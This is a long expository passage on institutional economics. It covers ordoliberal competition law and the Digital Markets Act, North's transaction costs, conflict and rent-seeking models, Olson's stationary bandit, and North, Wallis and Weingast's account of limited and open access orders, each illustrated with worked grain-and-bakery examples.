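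Eucken held that people must not use freedom of contract to take that freedom away from others. Hayek similarly notes that courts have long refused to enforce some contracts, such as gambling debts and promises of lifelong service. He would make every agreement in restraint of trade unenforceable too, without exception, and let anyone whom a cartel tried to coerce into complying claim multiple damages.

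Refusing to enforce a price-fixing contract may not be enough to protect competition. Three bakers who see one another's prices every morning can punish a price-cutter without going to court, and AI agents that set prices may learn to do the same.

### Performance and obstruction

Böhm called a society that runs on private contracts a private law society. Its members deal with one another as equals, and none can command another. The state enforces private law and keeps markets open, and it must justify anything else it does. In *Wettbewerb in der Privatrechtsgesellschaft*, Mestmäcker (2019) credits Böhm with showing that free societies depend on rules for peaceful cooperation, above all those of private law. This idea is close to Hayek's *nomos*, but Böhm worried about private power as much as about the state. A cartel that decides who gets flour has power over bakers even though it holds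 no public office. Competition removes that power because it lets the bakers buy elsewhere.

Ordoliberals therefore distinguish between winning by performance and winning by obstruction. A baker wins by performance by selling cheaper or better bread, and by obstruction by persuading the miller to refuse a rival flour. A rival who has to close in the first case has no grounds for complaint. Either method can leave the town with a single bakery, but only in the first case is it there because customers preferred it.

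Hayek draws much the same line. He calls a monopoly that rests entirely on superior performance "wholly praiseworthy", even if it makes large profits, and condemns only the prevention of competition. He most fears a monopolist's power to treat customers differently. Suppose a chain of bakeries cuts its prices only in the street where a newcomer has opened, and raises them again when the newcomer gives up. People in that street get cheap bread for a few weeks, but the price cuts discourage others from opening bakeries.

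But charging customers different prices can also be useful. A railway that charges some users more may be able to run services it couldn't afford at a single price. Hayek therefore opposes a general ban on price differences, and would forbid only those that a firm uses to control how others behave in the market. Telling harmful price differences from useful ones takes detailed knowledge of the trade, which he doubts any authority has. He would rather let injured rivals sue, with their lawyers paid out of the damages.

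### From Freiburg to Brussels

West Germany passed its Act against Restraints of Competition in 1957. Hayek approved of its opening, which declared agreements in restraint of competition invalid. But he complained that lawmakers had also made such agreements punishable, and so had to exempt the ones they didn't want to punish, until the rule lost most of its effect.

The Treaty of Rome, signed in the same year, set similar rules for what is now the European Union. Article 101 of the present treaty voids agreements that restrict competition but exempts some whose benefits reach consumers. Article 102 allows a firm to be dominant but forbids it to abuse its position, which fits the distinction between performance and obstruction. Behrens (2014), in *The "Consumer Choice" Paradigm in German Ordoliberalism*, argues that ordoliberal thought, with consumer choice at its core, strongly influenced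 EU competition law. The American Sherman Act of 1890 was another available model, and Hayek notes that many countries had imitated it.

Lawyers and economists still disagree about what such laws are for. Vanberg (2009), in *Consumer Welfare, Total Welfare and Economic Freedom*, discusses the three aims in his title, which can conflict, as the example of the bakers shows. Suppose the three bakers merge, and sharing one oven cuts the cost of a loaf from 2 coins to 1. If nobody else may open a bakery, the merged firm maximizes its profit by charging 3.5 coins and selling 50 loaves, which earns it 125. The customers' gain, which is what the bread is worth to them minus what they pay, falls from 160 under competition to 62.5. The sum of the customers' gain and profit rises from 160 to 187.5, so a judge who cared about total welfare would allow the merger, while one who cared about consumers would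 block it.

A judge who cared about economic freedom would ask why nobody else may open a bakery. If newcomers could bake at 2 coins a loaf, the merged firm would have to charge just under 2 to keep them out. Customers would lose nothing, and the firm would keep the saving as profit.

In practice a newcomer needs time and money to build a bakery, which weakens the threat of entry. The threat is weaker still for online platforms, because users want to be where other users already are. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 therefore puts special duties on "gatekeepers", very large firms whose platforms businesses use to reach customers. The tests for a gatekeeper include financial size and a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above rivals' services, and app stores have to let developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.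 The European Commission doesn't have to prove harm to competition in each case.

The Commission imposed the first fines under the Act in April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from steering customers to offers outside its App Store. It fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between a paid subscription and letting the company combine their personal data for advertising.

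The Act protects what the ordoliberals wanted to protect, though that doesn't prove that its drafters learned it from Freiburg. It relies more on fixed duties than on case-by-case judgement, which Hayek would have liked. But it selects firms largely by size, and he saw as little reason to penalise size as to assist it. A size threshold names no firm, yet its drafters can know exactly which firms it will catch. Buchanan's generality principle has the same weakness. The Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2025), a German foundation that promotes market economics, accepts that competition policy has to adapt to new technology, but insists that its core function is still to secure competition by performance.

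### Officials who imitate competition

Some monopolies are hard to avoid. A town, for example, needs only one set of water pipes. Eucken wanted the monopoly office to make such firms behave as if they faced competition, an idea that his student Leonhard Miksch developed further. Critics reply that this "as-if" standard gives officials discretion, because they have to guess what competition would have produced.

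Hayek calls the demand "literally meaningless", since nobody knows the lowest cost of a product until competitors have looked for it. His argument also applies to investment. Suppose one of several bakers pays 60 coins for an oven that cuts the cost of a loaf from 2 coins to 1. By charging just under 2, this baker can sell about 80 loaves and make about 80 coins, or about 20 after paying for the oven. If an official ordered the baker to charge 1, the new cost of a loaf, nothing would be left to pay for the oven, and bakers who expected such an order would keep their old oven. The official could allow for the price of the oven, but wouldn't know how much to add for the risk that it wouldn't work, because nobody can measure afterwards how large that risk looked at the time.

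This is a strong argument against setting prices in markets that others can enter. It is much weaker for water pipes, where no rival will enter and the owner can charge whatever it chooses unless an official sets a price by estimate. Eucken also expected open markets to eliminate most monopolies, leaving the office few to supervise. And the line between performance and obstruction doesn't depend on as-if prices, since a court can forbid a bakery to cut off a rival's flour without knowing what bread ought to cost.

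### How strong a state?

*Product Markets* (2022) describes state enforcement of competition as the central tenet of ordoliberalism. Enforcing competition requires a state strong enough to refuse favours to organised groups, and critics fear that such a state could use its strength for other ends. They also object that experts might write the economic constitution without asking the people who live under it. Wörsdörfer (2014), in *Freiburg School of Law and Economics, Freiburg (Lehrstuhl-)Tradition*, uses the contrast between norms that evolve and norms that come from an expert elite to separate Eucken and his fellow liberal Wilhelm Röpke from Vanberg.

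Defenders reply that the ordoliberals wanted a state that was strong but limited in scope, and that if it couldn't grant privileges, lobbyists would have none to seek. Hayek likewise thought that the only protection against organised interests was to take away the government's power to benefit particular groups. Vanberg adds that the Freiburg school used the word *Ordnung* (order) for the rules of the game, with no authoritarian meaning.

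Such a state might well be safe, but the reply leaves open how a country would get one. Politicians gain from handing out favours, and the groups that Eucken blamed for capturing laissez-faire have good reason to lobby a competition authority too. Brennan and Buchanan's advice to write rules as if rogues might hold office applies to the monopoly office as much as to a parliament.

### Evolved rules and designed rules

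In *Beyond Pragmatism*, the last chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan explained why he did not rely on evolution: "Evolution may produce social dilemma as readily as social paradise." The armed farmers show how a bad arrangement can last indefinitely, since they are stuck with 7 sacks each and neither can gain by disarming alone.

Hayek could answer that selection works between groups. If farmers in the next valley keep the peace and hold 10 sacks each, the armed valley may copy them or lose people to them. But the peaceful farmers must first find their own way out of the dilemma and then survive their armed neighbours. Hayek himself thinks that societies that acquired the traits needed for growth probably exterminated those that didn't. A rule that spreads by conquest helps a group to win, but the people living under it may still be miserable. Hayek also concedes that evolved rules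 may handle frequent small troubles well but rare disasters badly.

Hayek warns designers that they never understand the whole system. A reformer can judge one rule only by taking the others as given, because its effects depend on them. A limit on taking water from a stream works well if owners can sell their share and courts enforce the sale, but may waste water otherwise. Hayek says that nobody has yet built an entirely new system of law or morals from a knowledge of people's needs.

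Hayek's and Buchanan's views were closer than these remarks suggest. Hayek accepted that judges can develop the law badly and be unable to correct it, because overturning a settled rule is unfair to people who relied on it. He also thought that the law between landlord and tenant, and between master and servant, had favoured landlords and masters, the groups from which judges came. In such cases he wanted new legislation that applied only to the future. He also drew up a model constitution, and wrote that government is "of necessity the product of intellectual design". Buchanan declined to describe a good society in advance.

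Buchanan and Hayek still differed over how much to change at once. Buchanan compared piecemeal reform to repairing a machine with baling wire, which works only while the machine underneath is sound. He thought Adam Smith had succeeded by attacking trade restrictions as a system, and would have failed by attacking them policy by policy. Hayek expected lawmakers to improve the rules of conduct one part at a time while accepting most of the existing rules.

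Vanberg tries to join the two approaches by asking separately where a rule came from and whether people should keep it. In *The Freiburg School*, he treats the market order as something people choose, either explicitly or by leaving its rules in place. He would compare each rule with the available alternatives and judge it by whether the people who live under it find it desirable, so neither its age nor an expert's approval is enough. In support, he quotes Hayek as saying that the rules of law matter most to policy because people can deliberately alter them.

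This settles which test to use, but applying it still means comparing a known rule with an untried one. Hayek's warning therefore applies most strongly to changes that a community can't test on a small scale or reverse. A town can't test a new constitution the way it can test a new water rule, by trying the rule on one stream first.

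## North: institutions that make trade between strangers possible

Buchanan and Hayek disagreed about how people should get their rules, while Douglass North wanted to know how much the rules affect what people produce and trade. In the 1960s he visited a maritime museum in the Netherlands and noticed that the design of the model ships improved little over the years, but the ships carried fewer and fewer guns. Hodgson (2016), in *Introduction to the Douglass C. North Memorial Issue*, recounts how this led North to study ocean shipping between 1600 and 1850. Merchant ships had become more productive partly for reasons that didn't require better ships. Piracy had declined, so owners could manage with fewer guns, smaller crews and cheaper insurance, and larger markets let ships carry cargo in both directions and spend less time in port.

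### What it costs to make a deal

Transaction costs are the costs of finding a partner, measuring what is traded, agreeing terms and enforcing them. North adopted the economist Ronald Coase's point that markets are as efficient as the textbooks claim only when these costs are absent. He set out his theory in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990). In a 1992 essay that draws on the book, he says the cost of a deal depends on how hard the goods are to measure, how large the market is, how well promises are enforced, and whether people think the rules are fair.

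Measurement is costly because buyers rarely want the thing they can count. Someone who pays $3 for twenty oranges wants juice, flavour and vitamin C. An employer pays for hours but wants good work. The seller often knows more about these qualities than the buyer and may gain by hiding the bad ones. A buyer also has to find out which rights come with the goods, including whether anyone else has a claim on them. Contracts have gaps because nobody can check everything.

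Enforcement is costly for similar reasons. A judge has to find out what the parties promised and what they delivered, and needs the power to make the loser pay. The judge also has to be reasonably impartial, which North considers one of the hardest things for a poor country to arrange. Beliefs about fairness matter because measuring and enforcing are so expensive. If both were free, no one would gain by cheating, and what people thought of the rules would make little difference.

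Formal rules, informal norms and enforcement can each cut these costs, but they work best together. The grain farmer and the sheep farmer each gain 4 sacks by specialising and trading. If they are strangers, each might have to spend 2 sacks on checking the goods, 1 on agreeing terms and 2 on making sure of delivery. The total of 5 sacks exceeds the gain, so they don't trade. Standard measures set by law might cut the cost of checking to 1 sack, and a court that hears disputes might cut the cost of securing delivery to 1 as well. The deal then costs each farmer 3 sacks and leaves each 1 sack better off, before any tax for the court. If most traders also think it shameful to give short measure, checking and securing delivery might cost half a sack each, which raises the gain to 2 sacks. But standard measures are of little use if nobody punishes false scales, and a court can't handle all the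 disputes if everybody cheats.

### How often people have to meet

Traders who expect to meet again may not need these institutions. In the earlier example, each farmer gets 10 sacks when both keep the peace and 7 when both arm, and a farmer who raids an unarmed neighbour gets 12. Suppose they face this choice repeatedly, with a chance p of another round after each one. Each keeps the peace until the other raids, then arms in every later round. The threat to arm is believable because arming is the best reply to a neighbour who arms.

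A raider then gains 2 sacks at once and loses 3 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so keeping the peace is worthwhile if 3p/(1 − p) is at least 2, which means p must be at least 0.4. Neighbours with a nine in ten chance of meeting again expect nine more rounds, so they would lose 27 sacks by raiding. Strangers with a one in ten chance expect a ninth of a round, so they would lose a third of a sack, much less than the 2 they would gain.

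Cheating is also harder to deter when the victim may not notice it, as a buyer may not notice watered wine, though a farmer would always notice a raid. If the victim has only an even chance of noticing, the expected loss from cheating halves, and p has to be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. In a large market, a cheat can move on to people who haven't heard about the previous victim. And if the farmers know which round will be the last, both will arm in it because no later round remains in which to punish them. Keeping the peace in the round before then earns no reward, so they arm in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

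### From the village to the stranger

North describes a series of stages in which people solved these problems as trade spread. He doesn't claim that every economy passed through the stages in order, and he notes that many regions produced for export from the start.

In a village, people know one another well, so transaction costs are low. The threat of violence also helps keep order, because a quarrel between two people would affect everyone else. But households make most of what they need and specialise little. North adds that tribal societies tend to see innovation as a threat to the group's survival.

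When people trade beyond the village, they know less about their partners and have to spend more on measurement and enforcement. Where no state enforced contracts, religion usually supplied standards of conduct. How well these standards worked depended on how seriously the traders took them.

Long-distance trade brought two further problems. The first was that a merchant who stayed at home needed someone to sell the cargo abroad. He usually sent a relative, but as businesses outgrew families, merchants developed more elaborate accounts to monitor agents who weren't kin. The second was protecting goods on the way and enforcing agreements in foreign places. Caravans in Morocco around 1900 paid a toll called a *zettata* to a local chief, who treated any attack on the traveller as an insult to himself. This got the goods through, but the chiefs lacked the soldiers and political organisation to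 provide lasting property rights. In foreign ports, merchants came to rely on standard weights, notaries, consuls and their own courts, and they shunned traders who broke their word.

European merchants also found ways to move money and spread risk. A bill of exchange was an order to pay on a set date, and once merchants could sell the bills they held, they no longer had to wait for the money. Printed price lists made it easier to find out what goods were worth. By the sixteenth century, insurers were using printed policies with blanks for the ship, its master and the premium. Growing trade made such devices worth inventing, and they made more trade profitable.

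Factories and capital markets required people to commit money for years to others they would never meet. Shunning was no longer enough to enforce contracts, and North thinks only a state could do so at a bearable cost. The ruler then had to be constrained too, and North's main example is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained supremacy over the Crown. Faundez (2016), in *Douglass North's Theory of Institutions*, reports that historians dispute this reading. Some argue that English property was already secure centuries earlier. Others point out that it remained insecure for many people after 1688, including Irish landlords who lost their estates to English settlers.

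### How much of an economy goes on dealing

In *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970* (1986), Wallis and North tried to estimate the cost of transactions. They counted all the resources used by industries that mainly arrange exchanges, such as shops, banks, insurers and estate agents. In other industries they counted only the pay of people whose jobs mainly involve transactions, including managers, foremen, clerks, salespeople, lawyers and guards. They left out transport because moving a couch to a living room changes the product, much as making it does.

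Government was harder to classify. Their broad count includes all spending on defence, police, the post and general administration, plus the pay of transaction workers in other public services. The narrow count includes only the pay of transaction workers and soldiers. The table gives the results as percentages of gross national product (GNP), a measure of national income.

| | 1870 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
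| Wholesale and retail trade | 16.1 | 18.3 |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| Transaction workers in other private industries | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| Government, broad count | 3.6 | 13.9 |
| **Total, broad count** | **26.1** | **54.7** |
| **Total, narrow count** | **24.2** | **46.7** |

The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding, and the 1870 figure for government assumes the same share as in 1900. Shops grew little faster than the economy, and most of the increase came from finance, government and office work inside firms. According to Wallis and North, the increase happened because people dealt more with strangers, new technology favoured large firms that needed more coordination, and government took on a larger role.

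The estimate leaves out the unpaid time that people spend looking for a house or waiting for a buyer, so part of the rise may reflect a shift from unpaid to paid work. It also doesn't show whether a typical deal became more expensive. In a comment published with the estimate, Lance Davis showed why the distinction between the two kinds of cost can mislead, and concluded that only total cost matters. In a version of his example, a baker has to bake two loaves at 2 coins each for every loaf sold, so each sale costs 4 coins. If a dealer who charges 1 coin per loaf can manage the stock so that nothing is wasted, each sale costs 3. Transaction costs have risen from nothing to 1 coin, but everyone can be better off because the total has fallen.

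Another difficulty with using transaction costs to explain history is that, as Hodgson points out, they are only somebody's subjective estimate where there are no market prices. This makes it hard to test whether they caused a change in the rules. If any obstacle to trade counts as a transaction cost, a historian will also always be able to find one to explain the change.

### Why bad rules last

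North at first expected competition to eliminate inefficient institutions. In 1973 he and Robert Thomas described medieval serfdom as an efficient contract between lords and peasants. Faundez recounts how the historian Arcadius Kahan objected that only one side had the final say, and by 1981 North was comparing the lords to the mafia. By 1990, according to Hodgson, North accepted that inefficient institutions could survive even where markets were competitive.

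The suq is a bazaar economy found in North Africa and the Middle East. As much as 40 to 50 per cent of a town's workforce may be engaged in trade, but nobody publishes prices, and weights are only partly standardised. Buyers and sellers haggle over everything and try to find regular partners. Traders make money by knowing more than the other side, so they have no reason to make information easier to get. North thinks voluntary bodies could reduce the risks of trading this way, but would not be worth setting up without courts to support them. Merchants at medieval European fairs also gained from shrewd bargaining, but they could benefit from helping to set up a merchants' court or paying a prince to protect their goods, and these efforts gradually changed the rules for everyone.

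North uses the term "path dependence" to mean that past choices affect which changes are worthwhile now. Setting up a new system is expensive, and people have already learned to use the old one, signed contracts under it and come to expect others to follow it. Marine insurance is an example. In Britain, private underwriters gathered at Lloyd's coffee house, where they heard the latest news about ships and crews. Companies knew less and tended to attract the worse risks, so the private underwriters dominated. In France, Holland and the United States, companies took over instead. Christopher Kingston concludes that both arrangements were stable and that events such as wars helped decide which one a country got.

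Organisations also defend the rules they grew up under. In Spain's American colonies, the way to get rich was to gain influence over the bureaucracy, and people became good at it. After independence, the new states adopted constitutions inspired by that of the United States, but they tried to decentralise, failed, and gradually returned to central control.

Rulers may also keep bad rules because they are wrong about what the rules do. North (2005), in *Institutions and the Performance of Economies Over Time*, argues that experience may never correct people's beliefs about the economy, because conditions keep changing and people with different backgrounds draw different lessons from the same evidence. He regards the beliefs behind the communist economies that collapsed in 1989 as fatally flawed.

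### Is a rule more than ink?

The Latin American constitutions illustrate the main objection to defining institutions as rules, which is that a rule has little effect unless people expect others to follow it. Avner Greif and Christopher Kingston make this case in *Institutions: Rules or Equilibria?* (2011). The speed limit on highways in Massachusetts was 65 miles an hour, but the police never stopped cars doing 68 and sometimes stopped those doing 85. Drivers responded to what they expected the police to do. Saying that they followed an informal rule with a higher limit names their behaviour without explaining it.

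The same is true of the farmers' court. Its fine of 6 sacks deters farmers who think it catches half of all offenders. If they come to think it catches only a quarter, the expected fine falls from 3 sacks to 1.5 and they will arm, even though the law hasn't changed. Whether the judge fines offenders also depends on what happens to judges who don't.

Greif and others therefore define institutions as equilibria. In an equilibrium, each person does best by keeping to a pattern of behaviour as long as the others do. For Greif, an institution is a system of beliefs, norms and expectations that produces such a pattern. The economist Masahiko Aoki similarly defined institutions in terms of shared beliefs about how people play the game. According to Shepsle's *The Rules of the Game* (2016), North takes the rules as given and asks how people will behave under them, while the political scientist Randall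 Calvert and the economist Andrew Schotter treat the rules as part of a larger equilibrium that also needs explaining.

North's definition already included enforcement, so he never thought wording was enough. In 2005 he added that reformers can change only the formal rules, and will get the results they want only if informal norms fit the change and enforcement works as they expect. This answers the complaint about ink, but it doesn't explain why anyone enforces the rules. North had ended his 1991 article by asking how people develop the self-restraint that makes courts effective, and admitted that a complete answer was a long way off. His co-author John Wallis later accepted that the other approach had made progress here. Wallis (2019) says it solves the problem of how informal norms are enforced, because what people expect of one another is itself a constraint.

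The equilibrium approach also has a gap, since it is hard to explain why an institution would ever change if everyone does best by carrying on as before. Greif and Laitin (2004) note that such accounts trace change to outside causes, and try to show how an institution can gradually strengthen or undermine itself. There may also be several equilibria, as with driving on the left or the right, and people can learn from a published rule which one to expect. Greif and Kingston therefore regard the two approaches as complementary, and Hindriks and Guala (2015), in *Institutions, Rules and Equilibria*, combine them. North's definition is more convenient for someone choosing rules, because a legislature can vote on a rule but not on what people expect. Under the equilibrium approach, the legislature should also check before voting whether everyone who has to follow or enforce the rule will have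 a reason to do so.

### Are organisations institutions too?

Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions*, criticises North's distinction between institutions and organisations. He objects that a firm or a trade union has its own rules about who belongs and who decides, and that its members often want different things. He concludes that organisations must be a type of institution by North's own definition. The paper includes extracts from letters in which North replied.

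North agreed that organisations could be institutions, and explained that he treated them as single players only to simplify the analysis of a whole economy. Hodgson finds this reasonable, and compares it to calculating a spacecraft's path as if the craft were a single point. But he notes that North's last book, written with Wallis and Barry Weingast in 2009, again contrasted institutions with organisations.

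Treating an organisation as a single player does little harm when two bakeries compete for customers, but it is riskier when the organisation enforces the rules. The farmers see the court as a single enforcer, but inside it a judge, a clerk and a bailiff work under rules of their own. If those rules let the bailiff take bribes, the court may collect few fines, even if the law is well drafted.

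## Controlling violence before competition can start

A court can fine raiders only if it is stronger than they are. The example has so far assumed that the farmers' court is strong enough. In practice, somebody first has to disarm the people who could defy the court, or make keeping the peace benefit them more than fighting. Several economists think that this is harder than writing good rules, and that rules of property and contract have little effect until somebody has done it.

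### What a fight costs

In the earlier table, each farmer chose only whether to arm, but in most conflicts people also choose how much to spend. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, by the American economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), treats wars, lawsuits, election campaigns and industrial disputes as contests of this kind. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) surveys the research that followed.

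In the simplest model, two rivals fight over a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If they spend x and y, the first rival's expected gain, after subtracting its spending, is V·x/(x + y) − x. One more unit of spending adds V·y/(x + y)² to its expected winnings, so it keeps spending until this addition falls to 1, the cost of the unit. When both spend x, the addition is V/(4x), which equals 1 when x is V/4. Each rival therefore spends a quarter of the prize's value, and together they use up half of it, even if the fighting destroys nothing.

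If the prize is 20 sacks of grain, each of two rivals spends 5 and has an even chance of winning the 20, which leaves each with 5 on average. If they stayed unarmed and shared the grain, each would have 10. But neither can safely disarm, because the smallest effort wins everything against an unarmed rival. The waste grows with the number of rivals. When n rivals compete for a prize worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and the group loses (n − 1)/n of the prize. Three rivals use up two thirds of it, and ten use up nine tenths, or 18 of the 20 sacks.

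These fractions depend on how reliably spending wins fights. If each rival's chance of winning depends on the square roots of what the two spend, luck matters more, and each spends only an eighth of the prize. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no estimates of this relationship from real conflicts, so the loss of one half is a benchmark rather than a measurement.

People also fight over what they produce. Suppose two farmers each have 10 days to divide between farming and making weapons, and then fight over the whole harvest. One grows 4 sacks a day and the other grows 1. The better farmer gives up more grain for each day spent on weapons, so the better farmer spends about 4 days on them and the worse farmer about 8. Together they harvest 25 sacks instead of 50. The worse farmer wins two times out of three and gets 16.7 sacks on average, while the better farmer gets 8.3.

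Secure property would give the better farmer 40 sacks and the worse farmer 10. The worse farmer would lose from this, which is why Buchanan thought some redistribution might have to come before property rights. The better farmer also had little reason to become so productive. If both grew 1 sack a day, each could expect 5 sacks. If one farmer then quadrupled their daily output, their expected share would rise by 3.3 sacks and their rival's by 11.7.

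Rivals who can see that fighting is wasteful may divide the prize instead, but they still arm, because weapons help them bargain for a larger share. Caring about the future kept the farmers who met repeatedly peaceful, because a raider lost the benefits of later peace, but it doesn't always prevent war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a victory can weaken an enemy for years. Someone who expects to face the same enemy for a long time may therefore prefer one war now to paying for weapons every year.

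### Bandits who settle down

The American economist Mancur Olson thought that large populations usually escape anarchy because somebody conquers them. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) accepts that a small band can keep the peace by agreement, since each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit. But in a society of a million people, someone who helps establish order bears the full burden of doing so and gets only about a millionth of the benefit. He adds that nobody has ever found a large society that obtained order by agreement among its members.

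Mancur Olson got the idea of the stationary bandit while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his subjects heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit will take it. A stationary bandit who keeps the others out can tax the same people every year, and will collect more in the long run by leaving them enough to make work worthwhile.

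Suppose people produce 100(1 − t) sacks when the tax rate is t. They produce 100 if nobody taxes them, and nothing if the ruler takes everything. A ruler whose only income is tax collects 100t(1 − t), which is highest when t is one half. Output is then 50 sacks, of which the ruler takes 25 and the subjects keep 25.

Now suppose the rulers are a group that also earns a quarter of all market income and pays the same tax as everyone else. They receive the tax plus a quarter of what is left after tax, or 100t(1 − t) + 25(1 − t)². This total changes at a rate of 50 − 150t as t rises, so it is highest when t is one third.

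| Rulers' share of market income | Tax rate they choose | Output | Rulers receive | Everyone else keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| One quarter | 1/3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| One half | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove in general that a majority with market earnings takes less from the rest of society than an autocrat would. If its share of income is large enough (half, in this example), it takes nothing. But the example assumes that the rulers pay the tax too. If the group with a quarter of the income could exempt itself, it would tax everyone else at one half, as the autocrat does. Buchanan's generality principle rules out such exemptions.

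Even a secure autocrat neglects some useful projects. A ruler who takes half of all output won't build a bridge that costs 10 sacks and adds 15 to output, because he would collect only 7.5 in tax. An insecure autocrat does more damage. If an ox is worth 10 sacks and brings in 2 sacks of tax a year, a ruler who expects to last ten years gains more by leaving it with its owner, but one who expects to last three gains more by seizing it. Olson concludes that autocracies rarely have good economic results for more than a generation, because nobody can be sure who will rule next.

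### Buying peace with privileges

Olson's model starts with a stationary bandit who has already defeated everyone else. North, Wallis and Weingast (2009), in *Violence and Social Orders*, object that this assumes away the problem of controlling violence. In most societies through history, the king was only one of several people who could raise an army, so a theory has to explain why they didn't fight all the time.

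They argue that the armed leaders held back because they had more to lose by fighting. In a limited access order, which they also call a natural state, these leaders join with priests, merchants and other powerful people in a dominant coalition. The members share out privileges, such as the sole right to a trade or the right to form an organisation that the state will support. Keeping others out creates rents, which are income above what someone would need to keep doing the job. A person who would work for $10 an hour and receives $15 an hour has a rent of $5 an hour.

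Suppose two lords could fight over 20 sacks, and fighting would leave each with 5 on average. If each instead has a monopoly that brings in 8 sacks in peacetime and nothing in war, both do better by keeping the peace, even if neither disarms and no king enforces it. Their customers pay for this peace through higher prices.

The monopolies keep the peace only because the income from them stops when fighting starts. Income from trade along a dangerous road may stop this way, but income from a silver mine may not, because whoever captures the mine can keep digging. A privilege that a rival can capture adds to the prize, and in the contest model a bigger prize leads both sides to spend more on weapons. The privileges also have to match the lords' strength. A lord who grows stronger will ask for a larger share, and if the lords misjudge each other, they may fight. North, Wallis and Weingast give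 Nigeria's war with Biafra and the violence in the former Yugoslavia as examples of such failures.

On this account, abolishing privileges can restart a war. Suppose a reformer opens both trades to newcomers. Customers gain 14 sacks, but each lord's income falls from 8 sacks to 3, which is less than the 5 he would get from war. The customers could compensate each lord with 5 sacks and still gain 4, as Buchanan would have recommended. But a lord who keeps his army can demand more later, and if he disbands it, the customers may stop paying.

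North, Wallis and colleagues (2007), in *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World*, applied this reasoning to present-day policy for the World Bank. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, the paper's lesson is that a country with widespread violence should first build a basic limited access order and treat open access as a long-term goal.

The warning that ending a monopoly can lead to violence is useful to reformers, but monopolists can also use it as an excuse. A minister's cousin who controls the cement trade may say that the country will fall into violence without the monopoly. That claim is more credible if the cousin, or anyone who depends on the cousin's money, has soldiers.

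### How privileges become rights

In an open access order, any group that meets some general requirements can form a firm, party or association that the state will recognise. Britain opened the corporate form in 1844 by letting companies register at a government office instead of seeking a special grant. One army and one police force answer to the political system. Governments and firms still try to create rents, but newcomers keep competing them away, and independent organisations can mobilise against a government that misuses its soldiers. North, Wallis and Weingast counted perhaps 25 such countries in 2009, with about 15 per cent of the world's people.

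They give three "doorstep conditions" that make it possible for a limited access order to change into an open one:

- The law governs how members of the elite deal with one another.
- Elite organisations, including the state itself, outlive the people who run them.
- Political authorities control all the armed forces.

The condition about organisations is the least obvious. After the American Revolution, almost every state treasurer legally owned the treasury's accounts and the money in them. When a treasurer died, the state had to audit the accounts and sometimes spend years in court to recover its money. It's hard to make a long contract with an office that effectively ceases to exist when its holder dies.

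The three conditions can arise in any order, and a country that meets them all may still slip back. A country moves beyond them when members of the elite come to fear one another more than outsiders. A rival faction can easily take away a privilege that depends on a patron's favour. If everyone in the elite holds the same privilege as a right, they all have a reason to defend it, and it then becomes easier to extend to more people. On this account, Britain and the United States opened access between about 1800 and 1850, and France had done so by 1880.

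North, Wallis and Weingast use the British navy to show how such changes began. In the fourteenth century the Crown owned less than a tenth of the navy's ships, and towns supplied many of the others, along with their officers and crews. The Tudors started to centralise the navy, but supplying it still depended on personal connections. In 1665 the navy owed about £426,000 to Denis Gauden, the official in charge of its food, who had arranged credit from suppliers himself. New suppliers stayed away because those with better connections could expect to be paid first.

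In the eighteenth century the British navy paid its suppliers with bills that they could sell at once for cash. Suppliers no longer needed a friend in the navy office, and the navy could make several large firms compete for its contracts. Around 1700, no navy could keep a large fleet at sea for much more than a month, because bad food made the crews ill. In the 1750s Admiral Hawke kept a fleet at sea for six months and blockaded the French.

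The case shows that impersonal credit could make a state militarily stronger. It is weaker evidence that contracts had stopped going to friends, since North, Wallis and Weingast admit they don't know who the suppliers were or what connections they had with the government.

### A state strong enough to rob

Once a single authority controls all the soldiers, no rival lord can stop it from taking people's property. A state strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it, which Barry Weingast saw as the basic dilemma of any economic system. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) argues that limits on officials last only if officials see respecting them as in their own interest. Officials will respect the limits if they expect citizens to resist violations together, so he treats the defence of rights as a problem of coordination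 among citizens.

Suppose a ruler can take 4 sacks of grain from either of two villages. Resistance works only if both villages resist, and each must give up 1 sack to do so. If the ruler robs one village, the other would have to give up a sack to save its neighbour's grain. In a single encounter it has no reason to do that, so the ruler gets away with the theft.

The result can change if the villages expect to need each other again. Suppose they help each other until one refuses, and after that the ruler robs one village at random each year. By refusing to help, the lower village saves 1 sack now but loses an average of 2 a year afterwards. If the chance of another year is always p, helping is worthwhile when 2p/(1 − p) is at least 1, so p must be at least one third. If the ruler offers the lower village 1 sack of the loot to stay at home, p must be at least one half. A ruler who expects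 both villages to resist takes nothing.

For this to work, both villages have to recognise the same act as a breach. If the ruler imposes a salt tax that the upper village calls theft and the lower village calls ordinary revenue, the lower village will stay at home and believe it has kept its side of the bargain. Citizens therefore need to agree in advance on limits to what the ruler may do, and a written constitution can help by stating them. But a salt-making village and a salt-buying village will want different limits. Weingast thinks citizens will find it hard to settle such differences without some central means of doing so.

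The threat also protects people only when others expect to face the same troubles. If the ruler always robs the upper village, the lower village has nothing to fear and so no selfish reason to help.

### England after 1688

England's two political factions, the Whigs and the Tories, behaved somewhat like the two villages. Charles II gave the Whigs many grievances, but he kept his throne because enough Tories supported him. His brother and successor, James II, alienated the Tories as well, and in 1688 leaders from both factions removed him. They agreed that only Parliament could authorise taxes, that its laws bound the king, and that a king who broke the rules risked being removed as James had been.

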